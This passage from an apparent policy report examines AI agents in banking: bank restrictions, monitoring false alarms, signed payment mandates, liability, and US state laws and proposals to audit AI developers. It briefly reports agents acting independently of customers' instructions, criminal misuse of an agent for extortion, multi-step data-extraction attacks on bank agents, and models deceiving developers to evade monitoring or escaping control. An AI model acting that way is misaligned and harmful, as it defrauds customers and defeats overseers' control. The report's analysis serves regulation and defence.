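Lawful agents also log in to bank accounts, and in October 2026 several large US banks restricted them. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors on 13 October that unrestricted access by outside agents would expose customers and the bank to unacceptable risks (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*). Citigroup stopped third-party agents from logging in or making transactions, but customers can still let some approved services read their account data.

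The extent of the problem is uncertain. *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access* (Sunil, 2026) relays a report by the news site Axios, based on unnamed sources, that major banks had detected agents taking actions in customers' accounts that seemed independent of their instructions. Morgan Stanley, one of the banks named, said that it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Banks may not be able to detect them, however, because Axios found that they struggle to distinguish a person from an agent using that person's login, according to Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*. In some cases an agent had telephoned the bank.

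Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because agents could move customers' idle cash to wherever it earns more. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and if they had to pay 3 percent to keep that money, it would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, but a supervisor should ask which of them protect customers and which protect the banks' cheap deposits.

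Agents complicate monitoring even when they do what the customer wants. FATF's warning signs include a device shared by several parties, an IP address that doesn't fit the customer, and money that leaves an account as soon as it arrives. An agent that runs in its provider's data centre may give thousands of honest customers the same IP address. If it moves each customer's wages into a savings account on payday, money also leaves the original account as soon as it arrives.

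Suppose a bank has a million customers and 5 percent of them use agents. If one in 20 of those customers triggers an alert each month, the bank gets 2,500 more alerts. At ten minutes each, that is nearly three full-time jobs spent reviewing people who have done nothing wrong. Systems that compare customers with their own past behavior will also raise false alerts, because a customer's habits can change the day she starts using an agent to pay her bills.

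Validators should treat customers who use agents as a separate group, with its own false-alarm rate and thresholds, because relaxing these warnings for every session that looks automated would also relax them for criminals' agents. This requires the bank to know which sessions are run by customers' agents.

### Knowing the agent and whom it works for

Payment firms and others call proposals for identifying AI agents "know your agent", by analogy with the "know your customer" checks banks make on people. The aim is to establish who built or operates the agent, who its principal is (the person or firm it acts for), what that principal has allowed it to do, and whether the permission still stands.

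Google published one design, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025 with support from a group of payment and technology companies. It relies on "mandates", digital records with a cryptographic signature that lets anyone detect a later change. Suppose a customer asks her agent to buy running shoes for under $120. If she will be away during the purchase, she signs an intent mandate that sets out the request and its limits. If she is present, she signs a cart mandate for the particular pair the shop offers and its price, say $95. The card network and the bank receive a payment mandate, which records that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

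Card networks have taken related approaches. In April 2025, Mastercard announced a system that gives an agent its own substitute card number, which a bank can recognize and cancel without replacing the customer's card. Visa followed in October 2025 with a protocol that lets agents sign their requests to shops, so that shops can tell recognized shopping agents from other automated traffic.

These designs would let ordinary software reject a payment of $1,200 when the customer has signed a limit of $120, and a label on the transaction would let validators measure agents separately. The bank lacks these controls when an agent simply uses the customer's password. A signature proves only that someone with the customer's key approved the payment. It does not prove that her purpose is honest or that nobody deceived her, and a launderer with a valid account could sign valid mandates. The bank's checks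 on the customer therefore still matter as much as before.

### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong

US consumer law divides the loss according to whether a payment was authorized. Under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The bank then bears most of the loss. But if the consumer gave someone her card or login, that person's transfers count as unauthorized only after she has told the bank that the person may no longer use the account.

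The drafters had a relative or an employee in mind. The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, so it is unclear whether a customer who gives her password to an agent has given it to a person at all, or to the company that runs the agent. The likely results are:

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief's agent uses a stolen password | The bank, apart from a small share if the customer reports it promptly |
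| The customer's agent follows its instructions and buys something she regrets | The customer |
| The customer's agent has her password and pays far more than she allowed | Disputed: the customer under the shared-login exception, the bank if the exception does not cover software |
| An agent run by the bank's own contractor makes a wrong payment | The bank, at least initially |

The customer might also have a claim against the agent's provider, depending on their contract. Signed mandates would help in the disputed case by showing what she had allowed.

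Albu reports that officials think the law may need to be clearer about how customers authorize AI agents and who is liable. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it develops protocols for assigning liability, and its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person to approve any money leaving an account. That rule would settle many disputes over whether the customer authorized a payment, but it would also remove much of the reason for having an agent pay bills. Customers who get twenty requests a week may also approve them without reading them.

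The position is clearer for agents that work for the bank. US agencies proposed guidance in September 2026 under which banks would remain liable for what their service providers do when performing regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). A bank can require tests and documents from a contractor, but it has no contract with the company behind a customer's agent and may not know that company's name.

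### Living with agents the bank cannot validate

The OCC's November framework mainly concerns the AI that banks use themselves. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, it covers outside agents that interact through bank channels under operational resilience. For more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may document and test how it would detect a failure, contain it, suspend the system, recover and put things right, and those arrangements may cover outside agents. This makes sense because a bank can rehearse its own response to an agent it cannot inspect. For example, it could simulate a faulty update that makes one popular assistant pay thousands of bills twice, and time how long staff take to block that assistant without locking out its users.

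Such a block works only if the bank can recognize the assistant. A separate entrance for agents, with credentials the bank can revoke, would help it do that more than a ban would. If a bank bans agents but can't distinguish them from people, agents will still use its services and look like customers. Read-only access is a reasonable first step, and Sunil reports that many banks are considering it. They already offer similar access to budgeting services such as Quicken.

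The bank can then loosen the limits as it gains experience. It might let agents pay only businesses the customer has paid before, and require the customer to approve any new payee in the bank's own app, where the agent cannot give the approval. The bank also needs a cap on the total for each provider, because if 50,000 customers use the same assistant and each allows it $500 a day, a single fault or break-in could move $25 million in a day.

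Customers' agents will also send messages to the bank's own agents, and some of those messages will come from criminals. OSFI, the Canadian supervisor, warns in *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* that excessive permissions raise the risk of unauthorized actions, including attacks that extract data in several steps. The agent that answers outside agents should therefore have no access to suspicious activity reports, so that it cannot reveal one.

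No bank alone sees enough of an outside agent's behaviour to judge it. If an agent makes one odd payment at each of 40 banks, each bank sees only one. Banks could share the agent's identifier and a record of what it did. This would raise fewer privacy problems than sharing customers' records, provided the identifier belongs to the software and not to the person. Permission to share is probably not enough, since US banks' reports seldom mention using the sharing scheme they already have. FATF (2026) lists information sharing and the fight against fraud among the objectives of its British presidency, which runs until 2028.

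Fraud reports are probably the most useful information for banks to share. A victim who reports a scam to her bank also identifies the account that received her money. When her bank shares the report, the receiving bank gets a confirmed case of criminal money passing through its own monitoring, often within days. Its validators almost never get such cases. The bank can then check whether its system raised an alert on that account and, if so, whether the triage agent closed it.

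## Whether the regime can reach the companies that build the models

A bank's alert-triage agent and a fraudster's agent may run on the same language model, because a few developers supply most of the strongest models. In 2025, a criminal used Anthropic's ordinary coding agent to extort organizations. A supervisor can press a bank to restrict its own agent, but the model's developer is not a bank, and the bank's restrictions do not limit the fraudster's agent.

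### What gave bank supervision its force

SR 11-7 was guidance and not law, but large US banks built whole departments to follow it, mainly because of their position as banks, which AI developers do not share.

A bank needs a charter and, in practice, deposit insurance, and the government can take both away. AI developers have no equivalent. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, comes closest to creating one. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate an advanced model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the act gives the state no power to reject it because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

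Federal officials have shown that they can stop a model without a licensing system. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recounts that the Commerce Department imposed export controls when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, forcing the company to disable it. Officials lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations. Few banks face a sanction that harsh, but developers cannot prepare for a test without written criteria.

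Banks also face routine examinations, and Tolomia (2026) reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask them about AI in every one, mostly to gather facts. The Bank Service Company Act lets federal supervisors examine some of the work that outside firms do for banks. That might include a hosted model that triages alerts, but probably not the developer's training methods or its other customers. New York's AI office will sit inside the Department of Financial Services, which already examines banks and wrote the state's rule requiring tests of money-laundering monitoring systems. The office can write rules and may add reporting duties, but the RAISE Act does not mention inspections.

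Bank examiners see documents that a bank would never publish, partly because the examiners' findings stay private. Developers will send the New York office confidential summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers write these summaries themselves, and the state has no stated right to see the underlying tests unless it sues.

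The other difference is who bears the loss. A lender that trusts a bad credit model loses its own money, so it has a reason to validate the model even without an examiner watching. If the triage agent clears a launderer, the bank may pay a fine, but the developer probably loses a customer at most, unless its contract says otherwise. Banks don't bear most of the harm from laundering either, but authorities have compensated with large fines, such as TD Bank's roughly $3 billion. New York's maximum fine for a developer is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that counts as large, with $500 million in revenue, $3 million is 0.6 percent of annual revenue. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the original version allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million.

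### What a bank can demand of its vendor

SR 26-2 has a short section on vendor products. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methodology, but hold that the principles of model risk management still apply. Sound practice includes understanding the product's design, development data and performance, and checking its results once it is in use. If the vendor customizes the product, the bank should document and justify the adjustments. Bank staff or an outside party can validate the product.

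The section puts no duty on the vendor and, like the rest of SR 26-2, does not cover agents. A bank's contract therefore determines what it can obtain from the vendor. The bank could ask for a fixed model version, notice before any change, prompt warning of security incidents, and permission to attack the system in tests. A very large bank might get all of these, while a small one will probably have to accept standard terms. Small banks could pay one outside firm to test a model they all use. Each would still have to test its own setup, since Huyut's results suggest that the surrounding software changes how well a model works.

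A validator can run most of the tests described earlier for the triage agent without the vendor's code. The missing training data causes a less obvious problem. The validator of a credit score knows which borrowers the developers used to fit it and can test it on others, but nobody at the bank knows whether a rented language model was trained on the test cases. The validator can avoid this by using cases that are newer than the model or have never left the bank. Suppose the agent is right on 95 percent of published practice cases and 80 percent of last month's alerts. It may have seen the published cases in training, or the bank's alerts may be harder, but either way the bank should plan on 80 percent.

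However much banks test a model, they will not learn how well its developer keeps fraudsters from using it. Each bank validates its own use, so a hundred banks could approve the same model without anyone having checked the developer's safeguards.

### What state law requires of developers

Three states have passed laws aimed at the developers themselves. California acted first with SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York followed, and then Illinois in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

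| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Company must register | No | Yes, every two years | Yes, every year |
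| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, which is a plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no specific standards for these disclosures. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise little. FinCEN's proposal for banks has a similar weakness, though it would not protect a badly designed programme.

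Each duty has a rough counterpart in bank model risk management:

| Bank practice | Nearest duty for a developer | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of models | A public report on each new model at release | No list of models used only in-house |
| Validation | A summary of the developer's own risk assessments | No required independent test |
| Effective challenge | Staff in California and Illinois may report dangers anonymously inside the company | Nobody independent can hold a model back |
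| Internal audit | Illinois's yearly audit | None in the other two states |
| Suspicious activity report | Report of a critical safety incident | Far higher threshold |

The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from documenting risk processes to demonstrating that they work. The auditor must have staff or contractors with expertise in the safety of advanced models, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require that they be reviewed at its offices and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls and state whether the developer substantially complied with the framework and disclosure rules. The developer publishes a redacted copy.

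The Illinois audit is closer to a bank's internal audit than to validation. A validator tests the model, while the auditor mainly checks that the developer did what it promised. But the auditor also checks compliance with a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who doubts a developer's claim may have to look at the tests behind it.

Financial crime falls almost entirely outside these laws. They define a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. Theft and extortion count only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. The $25 million video-conference fraud would not qualify, because people directed it and the loss was one-fortieth of the threshold. Money laundering is not on the list of crimes, though an incident in which a model escaped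 its developer's control could qualify whatever the model did.

The incident-reporting rules have the same limits. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been harmed. But it need not report the theft of a model unless the theft leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. A bank must report a customer it suspects of laundering $5,000, but none of the three laws requires a developer to report a customer it suspects of fraud. The misuse reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish are therefore largely voluntary.

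Criminals can also use models the laws don't cover. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible in the three states, but only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold. A fraudster can download a model below that threshold to write convincing letters.

### Proposals to examine developers

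Several proposals would create something like bank examiners for AI developers. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Trump administration was considering a similar plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), but it was unclear what the new body would test or who would pay for it.

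Thomas, who had proposed such a body in April, has worked out the details. Its enforcement staff, separate from the people who design the tests, would audit a developer's work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, including models the developer uses only internally. A government agency would approve the body's rules, hear appeals, and write rules itself if the body failed to. Each developer would appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the body to sign off on evaluations and could lose it, although the company itself has no licence.

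*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the government do most of the examining. Accredited private firms would verify that developers follow their safety frameworks. Developers would choose these firms at first, but in the final phase the government would assign one for each area of risk. Anthropic has proposed government testing in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

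All of these plans focus on catastrophic risks. An examiner who checks whether a model can help build a weapon might not check whether it helps people launder money. The body would need a wider remit to matter much for financial crime.

### What banking suggests about the objections

Critics doubt that examiners would have anything reliable to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology complains that OpenAI's plan leaves the measurement methods, risk thresholds and assessors largely undefined. Bank examiners can check credit models by counting defaults, but they have lacked a reliable measure for laundering monitors. Some risks from AI developers' models are easier to measure than others. An examiner can ask a model to break into a test network and see within days whether it succeeds. But how often criminals misuse a model is as hard to measure as laundering, because victims seldom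 know which model a fraudster used.

Assessors also have a conflict of interest when the developer pays them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare industry funding to bond issuers paying for their own credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. Illinois bars developers from tying an auditor's fee to its findings, but the developer still chooses the auditor every year. An auditor that earns $1 million a year from a client and hopes to keep it for four more years risks losing $4 million in fees if it writes an unfavorable report. Bank validators have a similar conflict, since the bank employs them. Examiners can read a bank validator's work and question the validator, but the Illinois act entitles the state only to a redacted audit report. Assigning auditors to developers, as Americans for Responsible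 Innovation proposes, would remove most of the incentive to please the client.

The usual objection to a body like FINRA is capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. In response, Thomas proposes a board on which independent members outnumber industry members, as they do at FINRA by 12 to 10. Nguyen and colleagues worry that the public members' conflicts of interest could shift over time. AI companies backed the Illinois audit law, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). Their support could mean that the law is reasonable or that it costs them little.

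An ordinary government agency can also become more lenient without giving the industry any seats. In 2026 US bank supervisors narrowed their model guidance, made private findings harder to issue, and barred themselves from criticizing banks over reputation risk (Gibson Dunn, *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report (April 2026)*, 2026). Thomas argues that a private board would be better protected from politics than an agency, because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies.

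Opponents of examination can cite the same changes as a warning about its burden. PwC's *Reimagining the bank examination process* (2025) says that bank examinations take a great deal of staff time and distract from material risks, and that scoping one can take a couple of months. PwC advises banks, so it has heard the complaint from clients, but the new guidance also rests on 15 years of supervisory experience. The guidance is weak evidence against examining developers, though, because the agencies kept validation and effective challenge as principles. They cited experience and industry feedback but gave no figures showing that the old guidance had failed.

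Duties for developers would probably last longer in a statute than in guidance. The agencies withdrew SR 11-7, which was guidance, with a letter, while New York's regulation requiring tests of money-laundering monitors stayed in force. Congress could override state statutes, however, and the Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's plan specified such an override in far more detail than the safety measures.

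The shortage of examiners may be the hardest objection to meet. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, which no government pay scale allows. Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 models above the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If each took five people two months to examine, 30 models would need 25 full-time examiners and 200 would need 167. At $1 million each, those examiners would cost about $25 million and $167 million a year. The industry could afford that, and Thomas would raise the money through a charge on the companies that supply computing power. But the examiners would have to come from the same small group that developers want to hire. Nguyen and colleagues add that tests of advanced models can produce national security secrets, which FINRA's examinations never have, so many examiners would also need security clearances.
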